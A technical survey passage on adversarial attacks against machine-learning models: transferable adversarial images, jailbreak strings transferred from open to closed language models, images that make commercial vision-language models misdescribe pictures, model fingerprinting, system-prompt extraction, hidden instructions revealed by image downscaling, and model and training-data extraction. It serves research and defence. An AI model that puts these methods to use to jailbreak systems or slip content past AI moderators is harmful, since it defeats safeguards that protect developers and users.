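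For photographs, even a small cos θ can be enough. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' measurements imply that the smallest tailored change that makes a network misclassify a typical image has a length of about 50. An attacker who may alter each of 150,000 numbers by 16 out of 255 can make a change of length 6,200. If the loss were linear, a cosine of 50/6,200, or 0.8%, would be enough, and a random direction typically has a cosine of 0.26%. The loss of a real network is curved, so attackers need a considerably larger cosine. Still, the arithmetic makes it less surprising that networks of different designs can fail on the same altered picture.

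### Why models agree

The relabeling experiment suggests that adversarial changes exploit patterns in the data. If they do, that would explain why the gradients of separate models align at all, while Demontis and colleagues' account explains why some targets are easier to attack than others.

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review and benchmark of more than a hundred transfer attacks, gives some support to the idea that transferable directions come from the data. One of the attacks, the Distribution Relevant Attack, first fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients follow the distribution of the data in each class. It fooled the benchmark's 13 networks and defended systems 86% of the time on average, compared with 38% for a standard attack. But fine-tuning may also have smoothed the surrogate's loss, so the result doesn't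 cleanly separate the two explanations.

### Making an attack less specific to its surrogate

Wang and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 with 1,000 photographs, changing each pixel by at most 16 out of 255, and then tested the altered photographs on other networks. Any wrong label counted as success. The table gives a few of the results. Swin and ViT are vision transformers, which cut a picture into square patches. The other three are convolutional networks.

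| Attack built on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | Swin | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 49% | 55% | 33% | 19% | 12% |
| Ten steps | 100% | 37% | 18% | 16% | 8% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 100% | 58% | 37% | 28% | 15% |
| Momentum and random resizing | 99% | 71% | 57% | 45% | 28% |
| Loss on internal features (BFA) | 98% | 94% | 85% | 82% | 53% |
| Search for flat regions (MEF) | 99% | 95% | 91% | 88% | 68% |
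| Many random transformations (OPS) | 100% | 99% | 99% | 96% | 91% |

Taking ten steps instead of one doubles the success rate on the surrogate but lowers it on every other network in the table. The extra steps overfit the change to the surrogate, just as a model can overfit its training data. Most methods that improve transfer are ways to prevent this.

Momentum does so by steadying the gradient. The attacker adds each new gradient to a running total of the earlier ones and changes each pixel in the direction given by the sign of its total. If the gradient at one pixel is +1 for four steps, while at another it alternates between +1 and −1, the totals are 4 and 0. A direction that persists as the picture changes is less likely to be a quirk of how the surrogate responds to one version of it.

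Varying the input works in a similar way. The attacker randomly resizes and pads the picture before computing each gradient. The same kind of averaging keeps stickers and recordings working in the physical world, but here the transformations stand in for other models instead of other camera angles. OPS, which combines many transformations with random perturbations, had the highest average of the untargeted attacks in the benchmark, at 91%.

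Attackers can also look for a change whose slight variations all have a high loss too. If the target's loss looks like a slightly shifted copy of the surrogate's, a narrow peak on the surrogate may miss the target's peak, but a broad plateau will mostly overlap the target's. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reached the same view in *On Success and Simplicity*, which studies models that match pictures and captions. Two elaborate loss functions they tried raised success on the surrogate but hardly helped transfer. The usual attack on these models alters the caption, then the picture, then the caption again. Ren and colleagues dropped the last stage, chose the words to alter more carefully, and used an optimizer that favors flat regions. Their attack transferred 8% to 15% better than the best earlier one on a standard retrieval test and took about a third of the time.

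An attacker can also replace the loss on the final label with one that measures how far the surrogate's internal features have moved. Attackers hope that some features, such as those that respond to the object itself, matter to every network. Success depends heavily on which features the attack uses. An early method that weights features by their importance averaged 39%, no better than momentum alone. BFA, a refinement that tries to suppress the features specific to the surrogate, averaged 72%.

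The last method is to attack several surrogates at once. In the linear example, suppose each of three surrogates agrees with the target on 70% of the signs and they make their mistakes independently. One surrogate gives a shift of 0.4, which isn't enough. If the attacker takes a majority vote on each sign, the share of correct signs rises to 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4%, the shift becomes 0.57, and the attack succeeds. The gain disappears if the surrogates all make the same mistakes. In the benchmark, a momentum attack on four different convolutional networks raised the success rate on Swin from 28% to 65% and on ViT from 15% to 32%. An ensemble of "ghost" networks, made by randomly altering an existing network, reached only 18% on ViT. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity.

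They also warn that developers of new attacks often compare them with weak ones. Two later gradient methods had average success rates of 36% and 40%, compared with 53% for an older method. The success rate also overstates how well weak attacks work, because it counts every wrong label, including those that a network would have given without an attack. One network in the benchmark, trained to resist adversarial examples, mislabeled about 40% of the pictures under nearly every attack, and most of those errors probably have nothing to do with transfer.

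Targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong label, transfer much worse. BSR, which shuffles and rotates blocks of the picture before computing each gradient, had an average success rate of 74% when any wrong label counted, but 24% when it had to produce a particular one, even with 300 steps instead of ten. A method designed for targeted attacks succeeded on every picture against ResNet-50 but on only 3% against Inception-v3 and 1% against ViT. Apparently, the changes that move a picture away from its right label are more similar across networks than the wrong labels those changes lead to.

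### Text that transferred and images that didn't

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues showed that attacks built on open language models can work on closed ones. They used Greedy Coordinate Gradient to find strings of tokens that made the open models Vicuna and Guanaco comply with many different harmful requests, then gave the same strings to closed chatbots. When they tried several strings per request and counted a success if any worked, they succeeded on 87% of requests with GPT-3.5, 66% with PaLM 2 and 47% with GPT-4, but only 2% with Claude 2. Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, so it may have been an unusually good surrogate for OpenAI's models.

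However, *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) found that such strings transferred inconsistently across 13 open models. Models trained on people's preferences between answers were very hard to attack, even when the researchers optimized the string directly on them.

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what its developers trained it to refuse. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine et al., 2024) studied more than 40 open models that take images and text, and found almost no transfer of image jailbreaks between them. *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (Rando, Korevaar et al., 2024) independently reported the same failure. These results were surprising because adversarial images transfer between image classifiers, and text jailbreaks transfer at least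 sometimes between language models. Images had also looked like an easier route than text, since an attacker can adjust pixels far more freely than words.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that whether an attack transfers depends on what it changes. Two models can compute the same function with different internal representations. An attack that changes the input, which the models share, should therefore transfer, but one that changes a model's internal representation should not.

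Their proof uses a model that turns an input x into a list of H internal numbers φ(x) and takes a weighted sum of them:

f(x) = w · φ(x).

A second model stores Q⁻¹φ(x) instead of φ(x), where Q is any invertible matrix, and uses the weights Qᵀw instead of w. The two matrices cancel, so both models give the same output for every input, and any change to x affects both outputs equally. If the attacker instead adds δ to each model's internal numbers, the first model's output changes by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ).

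In the smallest example, two models each have two internal numbers, stored in opposite orders. The first model's output is the number in its first position, and the second model's output is the number in its second position. Adding 1 to the number in the first position raises the first model's output by 1 but doesn't change the second model's output.

If Q is a random rotation, the share of the effect that transfers is again a cosine, now of the angle between w and Qw. It is as likely to be negative as positive, and its typical size is √(2/(πH)). With H = 512 internal numbers, the typical size is 3.5%, and the chance that even half of the effect transfers is less than one in 10²⁷.

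Gupta and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in trained models. They trained ten copies of ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 from different random starting points. They used between one and seven of the networks to compute a single change that would make 20 pictures of one class look like another class. Changes to the pixels worked about as well on the remaining networks as on the attacked ones. Changes to an internal layer worked just as well as pixel changes on the attacked networks but hardly at all on the others, apart from occasional successes at the first layer. Attacking more networks at once made no visible difference.

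Researchers attacked language models with soft prompts, which are lists of numbers inserted where the model normally receives the numbers that stand for words. A prompt of 80 such entries made the attacked model more likely to help with harmful requests, but it rarely worked on other models of the same internal width. It could transfer only when the two models' representations were already closely aligned.

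These results are consistent with the success of feature losses on image classifiers. In those attacks, the attacker measures the effect inside the surrogate but changes the pixels, which every model receives as input. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, the attacker edits the model's internal numbers directly, which an attacker can't do to a closed model.

Gupta and colleagues argue that the real input of an image-and-text model is text. In their view, an image is more like a disturbance of the model's internal activity, because an encoder turns it into numbers and passes them to a language model. To support this, they optimized text strings on pairs of such models and tried them on 14 others. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100%, and the strings seemed to transfer better to models built on the same language model. They also made image jailbreaks that transferred when the language models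 received similar enough representations.

But the paper's own proof also applies to images, since they are inputs too. A change to the pixels would transfer perfectly between two models that compute the same function of text and image. The failure of image attacks to transfer would then mean that current models compute rather different functions of images, at least when it comes to refusals. On that reading, image attacks with other aims could still transfer.

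### Making commercial models misdescribe a picture

Image attacks built on public models can also work on the largest commercial models. Most are built using encoders such as CLIP, a public family of networks trained to give a picture and its caption similar lists of numbers. The attacker takes a source picture and a target picture, and adjusts the source's pixels until several public encoders give the two nearly the same list. The attacker then uploads the altered picture to a commercial model and asks for a description. If the attack works, the model describes the target picture, although a person still sees the source.

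M-Attack (2025) matches random crops of the two pictures instead of the whole pictures, which gives more detailed descriptions. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) compared M-Attack and its successor, FOA-Attack, with the paper's own method, VISTA, on 100 pairs of pictures. Each pixel was again changed by at most 16 out of 255.

| Attack | Queries to the target | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
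|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | None | 96% | 81% | 9% |
| FOA-Attack | None | 92% | 84% | 20% |
| VISTA, probing an open model | None | 93% | 81% | 64% |
| VISTA, probing the target | 121 per picture | 97% | 85% | 70% |

In VISTA, the attacker uses a model's answers to find which parts of a picture matter. The attacker covers each region in turn, asks the model to describe the result, and also asks leading questions about the target's content. Regions that change the answers most when covered get a larger share of the budget. The gradients still come from eight public encoders. In the version without queries, the attacker asks Qwen3-VL, an open model, and never contacts the model under attack.

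The older attacks did about as well on GPT-5 and Gemini without any of this. But on Claude, removing the map of regions cut the querying version's success rate from 70% to 19%.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, suggest why such a map would help. They compared the fifth of each picture that different models weight most heavily. The regions for LLaVA, an open image-and-text model, overlapped with those for two CLIP encoders no more than randomly chosen regions would. In both cases, the shared area divided by the combined area was 0.11. An attacker who follows one encoder's attention may therefore direct much of the attack at parts of the picture that have little effect on the target. Regions chosen because they match a caption overlapped with LLaVA's twice as much, at 0.22, and covering them damaged its descriptions more than covering random regions did.

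### An easier goal than a jailbreak

These results don't contradict the 2024 failures, because the attacks have different goals. To make a model misdescribe a picture, an attacker only needs to move the picture's encoding toward that of another ordinary picture. Public and commercial encoders have probably learned from similar pictures and captions, so they are likely to encode a dog or a rusty boat in roughly similar ways. The language model then processes the wrong information as it normally would, and its safety training doesn't lead it to refuse. A jailbreak picture has to make the language model do something its developers trained it to avoid, and how a picture could do that depends on how the particular model's encoder is connected to its language model.

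The studies of misdescription also define success fairly loosely. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy asked a language model to rate, from 0 to 1, how similar the description of the altered picture was to that of the target, and counted 0.3 or more as success. When they instead checked for three keywords chosen for each target, the attack with the 97% success rate on GPT-5 produced at least one keyword for 91% of pictures and all three for only 22%.

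Some attackers need to achieve only the easier goal. Someone trying to get a forbidden photograph past an AI moderator needs the model to mistake the photograph for something harmless, but doesn't need the model to break any rules. However, the tests used everyday photographs, and a model trained specifically to spot forbidden pictures may be harder to fool.

### Using queries to correct a surrogate

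VISTA's second version belongs to a family of attacks that combine a surrogate with a limited number of queries. In the linear example, adding a surrogate cuts the number of queries by about two thirds. Without one, the attacker needed about 5,000 queries to cross the margin of 0.5. A surrogate that agrees with the target on 70% of the signs shifts the score by 0.4 without any queries, which leaves a gap of 0.1. The attacker then reverses the change to one input at a time and checks the score. The surrogate has the wrong sign for three in ten inputs, and reversing the change to one of these lowers the score by 0.0002. The attacker needs 500 such corrections to close the gap, and finding them takes about 1,670 queries.

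Chatbots don't show the attacker a score, which makes their feedback harder to use. In Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's tests, AttackVLM, an earlier method that refines its picture using the target's answers, succeeded on 3% of pictures with GPT-5 and on none with Claude. VISTA uses the target to find where to put the change and the surrogates to choose its direction. Its 121 queries to the target raised the success rate by only four to six percentage points over probing an open model instead, which for most attackers is hardly worth the risk of being noticed.

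### Newer models and the choice of surrogates

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, found that M-Attack's gradients were very unstable. Two random crops that shared 60% of their area gave gradients with a cosine similarity below 0.1, because shifting a picture by even a few pixels changes what falls into each patch of a vision transformer. M-Attack-V2 averages the gradients of ten crops at each step. If the crops' errors were unrelated, this would cut the variance to a tenth. With an average correlation of 0.1, the variance would fall only to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%. The new version also uses momentum and a few pictures similar to the target.

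The attack used no queries and was tested with 100 pairs of pictures on models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic. The last column shows the results when two surrogate models from outside the CLIP family are added.

| Target | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | M-Attack-V2, more surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% | 73% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% | 75% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 76% | 83% |
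| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 95% | 99% |
| Grok 4.7 | 95% | 98% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% | 99% |

M-Attack-V2 had succeeded on every picture with GPT-5, so OpenAI's newer models resist it better. Its success rate against Anthropic's models rose from 67% for Claude 3.7 to 97% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Zhao and colleagues used different language models to judge the older and newer targets, which could account for part of either change. The figures are also noisy. For GPT-6 Luna, they report both 58% and 76% under what look like the same settings. A larger test with 1,000 pairs gave 61% for GPT-6 Luna and 53% for GPT-6 Astra.

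Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) make a cleaner comparison in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, using one judge, 1,000 pairs and a stricter similarity threshold of 0.5. Their attack filters out the fine-grained part of the gradient, which tends to be specific to the surrogate. It succeeded on 67% of pictures with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 51% with the newer Gemini 3 Flash. The rates were 47% for GPT-5.2 and 45% for GPT-5.4, and Claude Opus 4.6 was the easiest commercial target at 77%. Some companies' newer models seem harder to fool, but there is no general trend, and these papers don't show whether the developers were trying to stop such attacks.

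Letting the model reason before answering made little difference to the attack's success rate, which went from 45% to 46% on GPT-5.4 and from 77% to 74% on Claude Opus 4.6. The model has already misread the picture by the time it starts to reason. Zhao and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 detected something odd in an altered picture and zoomed in on it, but still described the target.

The choice of surrogates made a far larger difference. When Yuan and colleagues replaced their three CLIP encoders with one, success fell to 6% on GPT-5.4, 23% on Claude and 14% on Gemini. Zhao and colleagues tried pairs of encoders that divide pictures into patches of different sizes. The pair with 32-pixel-wide patches succeeded on 70% of pictures with Claude 3.7 and 79% with GPT-4o. The pair with 14-pixel-wide patches succeeded on 94% with GPT-4o but only 6% with Claude 3.7, so a test using only that pair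 would have made Claude 3.7 look nearly immune.

This may also be why results for the same attack vary so much between papers. M-Attack succeeded on 9% of pictures with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's tests and on 42% in Yuan and colleagues' tests, even though the second group used a stricter threshold. A low success rate for a transfer attack is therefore weak evidence that the target is robust, since another attacker may pick better surrogates.

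Reducing the budget limits these attacks more reliably. At a budget of 8 out of 255, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 44% to 51% of pictures with the three GPT-6 models, and at a budget of 4, on at most 20%. With Grok 4.7, it still succeeded on 98% of pictures at a budget of 8 and 57% at a budget of 4. Changes at the full budget of 16 are visible but easy to miss. Zhao and colleagues told people to look for altered pictures, and those people picked out 42% of them at a budget of 16 and 27% at a budget of 8.

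## How can an attacker identify the algorithm and training data, and how much does it help?

An attack using one pair of public encoders fooled Claude 3.7 on 70% of pictures, while an attack using another pair fooled it on only 6%, so an attacker can gain a lot by finding out what a target is built on. Developers often publish this information. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) notes that Writer, which sells language models, names another lab's model, GLM-5.2, as the base of its Palmyra x6.

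Other companies reveal the algorithm indirectly. Cohere sells an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. It published the model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) points out that BERT, a public language model, uses the same type of tokenizer, so Cohere's model is presumably a variant of BERT. When the researchers trained a BERT model to imitate commercial embedding models, Cohere's was easier to copy than OpenAI's. The copying cost less than $300.

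### Identifying a language model from its answers

An attacker can ask a chatbot which model it is, but the answer is often wrong. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) reports that Microsoft's Phi-3-mini identified itself as GPT-4 and SOLAR, another open model, as GPT-3. This usually happens because developers train models on text from other models. Only one of the models tested correctly gave its exact version, and an application's owner can tell any model to give a false name.

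A wrong answer can still help an attacker identify a model if the model gives it consistently. Pasquini and colleagues looked for questions that different models answer differently, but that each model answers in much the same way whatever instructions the application adds. Good ones include "Who created you?", requests that models refuse (each has its own way of refusing) and sentences that mix languages. A small neural network then compares the answers with those of known models.

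The method picked the right one of 42 model versions 95.3% of the time with eight questions and about 90% of the time with three. The test applications used system prompts (the owner's standing instructions to the model) and settings that were absent from the network's training data. Accuracy fell to 81.2% for models that the researchers had left out of the network's training but whose answers were on file. Llama-3-70B-Instruct was the hardest model to identify, mainly because the method confused it with versions that other developers had fine-tuned (trained further).

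Parikh's method needs only one-word answers. Asked to name a smell, most models say "lavender", but a model that says "petrichor" tends to say it again. Parikh recorded how often each of 94 models gave each answer to 96 such questions. To identify an unknown system, the method adds up, for each candidate model,

log [ (n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1·V) ]

over all the questions. Here N is the number of times Parikh asked that model the question, n is how often it gave the answer now observed, and V is roughly the number of different answers that all the models gave. The candidate with the highest total wins. This is a naive Bayes classifier, the same kind of model as one of Lowd and Meek's spam filters.

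Suppose one model said "petrichor" five times out of six, another never said it, and V is 20. The fractions are then 5.1/8 and 0.1/8, so a single "petrichor" makes the first model 51 times as likely as the second. Most answers are much less distinctive, so the method needs many. It identified the exact model 54.5% of the time with 10 answers, 78.2% with 20 and 92.5% with 40. A short system prompt lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points.

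These figures apply to models the attacker has on file. For any other model, the attacker can at best look for related ones. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) used single-token answers to assign 165 models to their families and got 59.5% right, compared with 18.4% by chance. Billed token counts are less reliable. In *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026), a test based on them worked perfectly on the model pairs used to develop it, but detected only half of the related pairs it could assess in a new set.

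A quick test is worthwhile even when the provider names its model. Parikh spent $7.20 checking 96 services that each claimed to run a particular open model, and 92 matched. One that advertised Llama 4 Maverick was running Gemma 4, so an attacker who used Maverick to prepare an attack would have had the wrong surrogate.

Once the attacker knows the version, they can do most of the work away from the target application. If the model is open, they can download it and compute gradients. If it is closed, they can practice through the developer's own interface, where the application's query limits don't apply and its owner won't notice. An owner who wants to prevent identification can intercept the most revealing answers. When Pasquini and colleagues blocked two types of these answers, identification accuracy fell by more than half, but asking other questions restored most of it. Even with 30 ordinary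 requests, of the kind honest users send, accuracy reached about 90%.

An attacker with a program on the same machine can also use hardware signals. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which an attacker who shared a server with a model recovered the sizes of all its hidden layers. *JudgeStealer* (2026) cites an attack that infers a language model's family from the pattern of memory use on a small device. The photo service's customer has no such access because they only send pictures over the internet.

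### Preprocessing and hidden instructions

Many services shrink large pictures before passing them to the model. In August 2025 the security company Trail of Bits described pictures that look harmless at full size but contain readable instructions when shrunk. These pictures worked on several Google products, among others.

The simplest way to shrink a picture is to keep only one pixel from each block. If a service reduces the width and height to a quarter, it keeps one pixel in 16, so an attacker who controls those 6% of the pixels controls everything the model receives. Other methods blend neighboring pixels, and software libraries implement the same method slightly differently, so the attacker has to know which method and implementation the service uses. Trail of Bits found this out by submitting test pictures with regular patterns, such as checkerboards, which each method distorts differently.

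Even an attacker who has all the parameters benefits from knowing the preprocessing, because a change computed for the wrong version of a picture may partly vanish when the service shrinks it. An attacker who doesn't know the preprocessing can look for a change that works on average across several plausible methods, as with camera angles, but the change usually has to be larger.

Language models have hidden text as well as hidden preprocessing. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of attacks on hosted models, simple questions reliably extract system prompts, including those of commercial services. An attacker can also estimate the length of the hidden text from bills. Parikh was billed 1,247 input tokens for asking Grok 4.7 a one-line question that counted as only 12 tokens on GPT-4o, which suggests more than a thousand tokens of added text. Knowing the hidden text should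 help an attacker optimize an input to work alongside it. In the attacks on audio models, recordings optimized for one instruction worked much less often with others.

*Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* (2023) showed how to infer the settings that control how randomly a service picks each token. The estimated cost ranged from $0.80 to $40 per model for four GPT-3 models. An attacker who knows the settings can predict how much the replies will vary between attempts, but still has to work out what to send.

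### Recovering the parameters

Model extraction means reconstructing a model from its answers. It is easy for a linear model that returns its score,

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b.

The attacker first sets every input to zero, and the model returns b. They then set each input in turn to 1, leaving the rest at zero, and the model returns b plus that input's weight. If a model with three inputs returns 2, 5, 1 and 2.5, then b is 2 and the weights are 3, −1 and 0.5. A model with n inputs takes n + 1 queries.

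Any n + 1 inputs that give independent equations will work, so the attacker can use ordinary-looking data instead of zeros and ones. Many linear classifiers return a probability p instead of the score, but the attacker can recover the score by computing log(p/(1 − p)). *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) notes that Tramèr and colleagues extracted the exact weights of such a classifier through its public interface in 2016.

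Extracting the linear classifier with 10,000 inputs takes 10,001 queries. Disguising a single example by trial and error took about 5,000, and the attacker would have to start again for the next one. Extraction therefore takes fewer queries for anyone who wants to disguise more than two examples.

Neural networks are much harder to extract. Many are built from neurons that switch on or off, and the network is exactly linear as long as none of them switches. The attacker searches for inputs where a neuron switches, because the slope of the output changes there. With enough of these inputs for one neuron, the attacker can work out the direction of its weights. The attacker does this for each neuron in the first layer and then moves on to the next layer.

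The newest version of the attack needs only the labels the model outputs. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) extracted networks trained to recognize digits and clothing, with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. The copies gave the same label as the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 random inputs. The attacker has to know the architecture and be able to submit any numbers as input, and the service has to compute with high precision. An attacker limited to ordinary image files, which have 256 brightness levels per color, couldn't submit the inputs the attack needs.

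The methods don't yet scale to modern image networks, which have millions of parameters. A network with six layers of 16 neurons that reads 784-pixel images of digits has roughly 14,000. *Normal Alignment* (2026) reports that label-only extraction typically recovers only the first hidden layer, with exceptions for some networks. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct two networks that sort small photographs into ten classes. Their copies agreed with the originals on only 56% and 58% of pictures, even though the researchers had access to the originals' gradients, internal activations and some of their parameters.

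Biswas and colleagues also explain why a copy can agree with a model without having the same parameters. Doubling all the weights leading into one of these neurons, along with its bias, and halving the weights leading out leaves the network's output unchanged. This doesn't hinder an attacker who wants adversarial examples, because two networks that compute the same function also have the same gradient.

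### The last layer of a production language model

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered one layer of models that OpenAI was selling at the time. In its last step, a language model multiplies a list of h internal numbers by a table W, which has a row for every token in the vocabulary:

scores = W · g(p),

where p is the prompt and g(p) is the list. The vocabulary is far larger than h. If h were 2 and the vocabulary had five tokens, each answer would be a list of five scores, but every answer would be a combination of the same two lists, the columns of W. After two independent answers, a third would add nothing new. An attacker can therefore keep sending prompts until the answers stop adding anything new, and the number of independent answers is h. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model used as a test, the count leveled off at 2,048, the correct value.

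The same answers also reveal W, up to an unknown mixing of its columns. The services returned probabilities for only the top few tokens, but they let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. The researchers could therefore work out every token's score by raising different tokens into the top few.

They extracted the whole last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. They also found h for GPT-3.5-turbo for under $200, and estimated that extracting its full last layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder or more expensive. Interfaces now typically return at most 20 token probabilities, according to *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026).

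The last layer is of little direct use for building adversarial examples, because the gradient with respect to the input depends on all the earlier layers. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) says the hard question is what an outsider can learn about the next layer down. The value of h may still help an attacker narrow down which model a service is using.

Recovering the last layer helps an attacker much more if all the earlier layers are public. Companies often take a public encoder and train only a new last layer for their own task, and *From Models to Services* lists an attack that recovers such layers. The attack needs few queries, by the same calculation as for linear models. The attacker runs their own copy of the encoder to get the h internal numbers for each input, and treats those as the inputs of a linear model. If h is 768, 769 suitable queries that return scores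 are enough. An attacker who knows which public model the photo service is built on would then have white-box access, provided that the company left the encoder unchanged.

### Training a substitute on the target's answers

An attacker doesn't need an exact copy of the target. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, Jha and colleagues trained a surrogate, which they call a substitute, using only the target's labels.

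Their attacker starts with a few inputs of the right general kind and asks the target to label them. They then train a network on the labeled inputs. Random noise doesn't work as extra training data, because it is too unlike what the target normally receives. Instead the attacker makes new inputs from the old ones:

x′ = x + λ · sign(∇ₓF(x)),

where F(x) is the surrogate's score for the label that the target gave, and λ is the size of the step. This is the fast gradient sign method put to a different use. It moves each input in the direction in which the surrogate's answer changes fastest, and the target's labels for the new inputs show the surrogate where it is wrong. Each round doubles the number of inputs.

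The main target was a network hosted by MetaMind, a service that trained classifiers on customers' data without letting them see the result. Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection, and got back a classifier that was right 94.97% of the time. Acting as the attacker, they then drew 100 digits with a laptop trackpad and expanded them to 6,400 inputs in six rounds, each doubling the set. The surrogate classified only 67% of real digits correctly, but 78.72% of the adversarial examples built on it fooled MetaMind's network. When they started from 150 MNIST test images instead, 84.24% did. The changes were as large as 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, which is clearly visible but leaves the digits readable to people.

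An attacker can save queries in later rounds by generating new inputs from only some of the existing ones. After three full rounds, for example, adding 400 inputs in each of the next three would bring the total to 2,000 instead of 6,400. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports attacks using just 800 queries against classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, which misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of the adversarial examples.

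These results were important because the attacker had neither the parameters nor the training set. But they are limited evidence about commercial AI, because the researchers chose the task and supplied the training data for the classifiers that the companies hosted. Ilyas and colleagues point out that the Google service was meant for customers' own data, unlike Cloud Vision, which Google had trained on large amounts of its own data. Classifying handwritten digits is also an easy task to imitate. On traffic signs, with 43 classes, the attack succeeded 64% to 69% of the time against a network that Papernot and colleagues had trained themselves.

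### Finding out what a model was trained on

In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to determine whether a particular example was in a model's training set. This works because training lowers the loss more on the training examples than on others, so the model tends to be unusually confident in its predictions on training examples. The attacker can estimate the size of this difference by training a "shadow" model on similar data and comparing its outputs for examples inside and outside its own training set.

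In their study of combined attacks, Liu and colleagues used this method on an image network, ResNet18, and were right 66.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training pictures typically need a larger adversarial change than other pictures, and accuracy rose to 85.1% when they also measured the change each picture needed. Having some of the real training pictures was no advantage in their tests, where an attacker who used those instead of a shadow model was right 63.1% of the time.

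Full access gives a stronger signal. *LeakBoost* (Kravchik Taub, Grabovski and colleagues, 2026) starts with random noise and adjusts it until it produces nearly the same internal activity in the network as the picture being tested. It then runs an existing membership test on the adjusted noise. Success is the chance that a random training picture scores higher than a random picture from outside the training set, which would be 0.5 for a useless test. *LeakBoost* raised this chance from 0.53–0.62 to 0.81–0.88.

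Membership inference works less well on large language models. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tested one of the strongest known methods on models of up to a billion parameters, and the same measure stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. A language model is usually trained on each passage only once or a few times, among billions of words, so a single passage has little effect on the model.

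The attacker must already have the example they are testing, and the test shows only whether the model trained on it. For building adversarial examples, it is more useful to know whether the developer used a particular public collection, and a weak test may be enough to show that. Suppose a test is right 55% of the time, both on examples the model trained on and on those it didn't. Out of 1,000 examples from the collection, it would flag about 550 if the model had trained on them and 450 if it hadn't, and chance would rarely move either number by more than 30 or so. The test is hard to calibrate, however, because the attacker needs similar examples that are known not to have been in the training set.

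The attacker can also try to infer properties of the training set as a whole, such as what share of its faces are women's. Liu and colleagues trained shadow models on datasets with different shares and compared these models' outputs with the target's. This method was right 89% of the time, or 96% using adversarial examples. But the shadow models have to resemble the target, and usually share its architecture, so the attacker must already know something about the target.

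### What each kind of knowledge is worth

Few experiments change one thing the attacker knows and keep the rest the same. Suciu and colleagues offered a scheme for doing so in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018). The first three letters of FAIL stand for what the attacker knows about the features the model uses, the learning algorithm and the instances, or training examples. The L stands for leverage, which is the set of features the attacker can change. Each can be partial, so a researcher can, for example, tell the attacker about only half of the features and measure how much less effective the attack becomes.

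The table gives the clearest comparisons among the studies covered here. The percentages are attack success rates, which are comparable within a row but not between rows because the perturbation budgets differ.

| What the attacker knows | Test | With this knowledge | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The architecture | Digits, surrogate trained on the target's labels | 76% | 43% to 66% |
| Images from the target's collection | Digits, MetaMind | 84% | 79% |
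| The exact training images | Digits, small change | 26% | 6% |
| The exact training images | Digits, larger change | 98% | 43% |
| The defense | Defensive distillation, attacker has the parameters | 100% | 0.5% |

The first row comes from a test in which Papernot and colleagues built nine surrogates for one target, only one of them with the target's own architecture. They conclude that the choice of architecture has a limited effect, since every surrogate worked to some extent. But a drop of at least ten percentage points is substantial, and the largest drop came from leaving out convolutional layers, which are standard for images. The matching surrogate was also the most accurate of the nine, which may account for part of its advantage. In the traffic-sign test, though, attacks from a surrogate with 60% accuracy transferred at least as well as those from surrogates with 71% accuracy.

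The second row slightly overstates the value of having the same kind of data as the target, because the attacker also started with 150 images instead of 100.

The rows on exact training images come from a test in which Szegedy and colleagues split a set of digit images in half. They compared a network that had the surrogate's architecture but was trained on the other half with one that had a different architecture but was trained on the same images as the surrogate. Sharing the training images helped the attacker more than sharing the architecture, by a factor of about four, which fell to about two when the attacker could make larger changes. The networks were tiny by today's standards, so these ratios may not hold for large ones.

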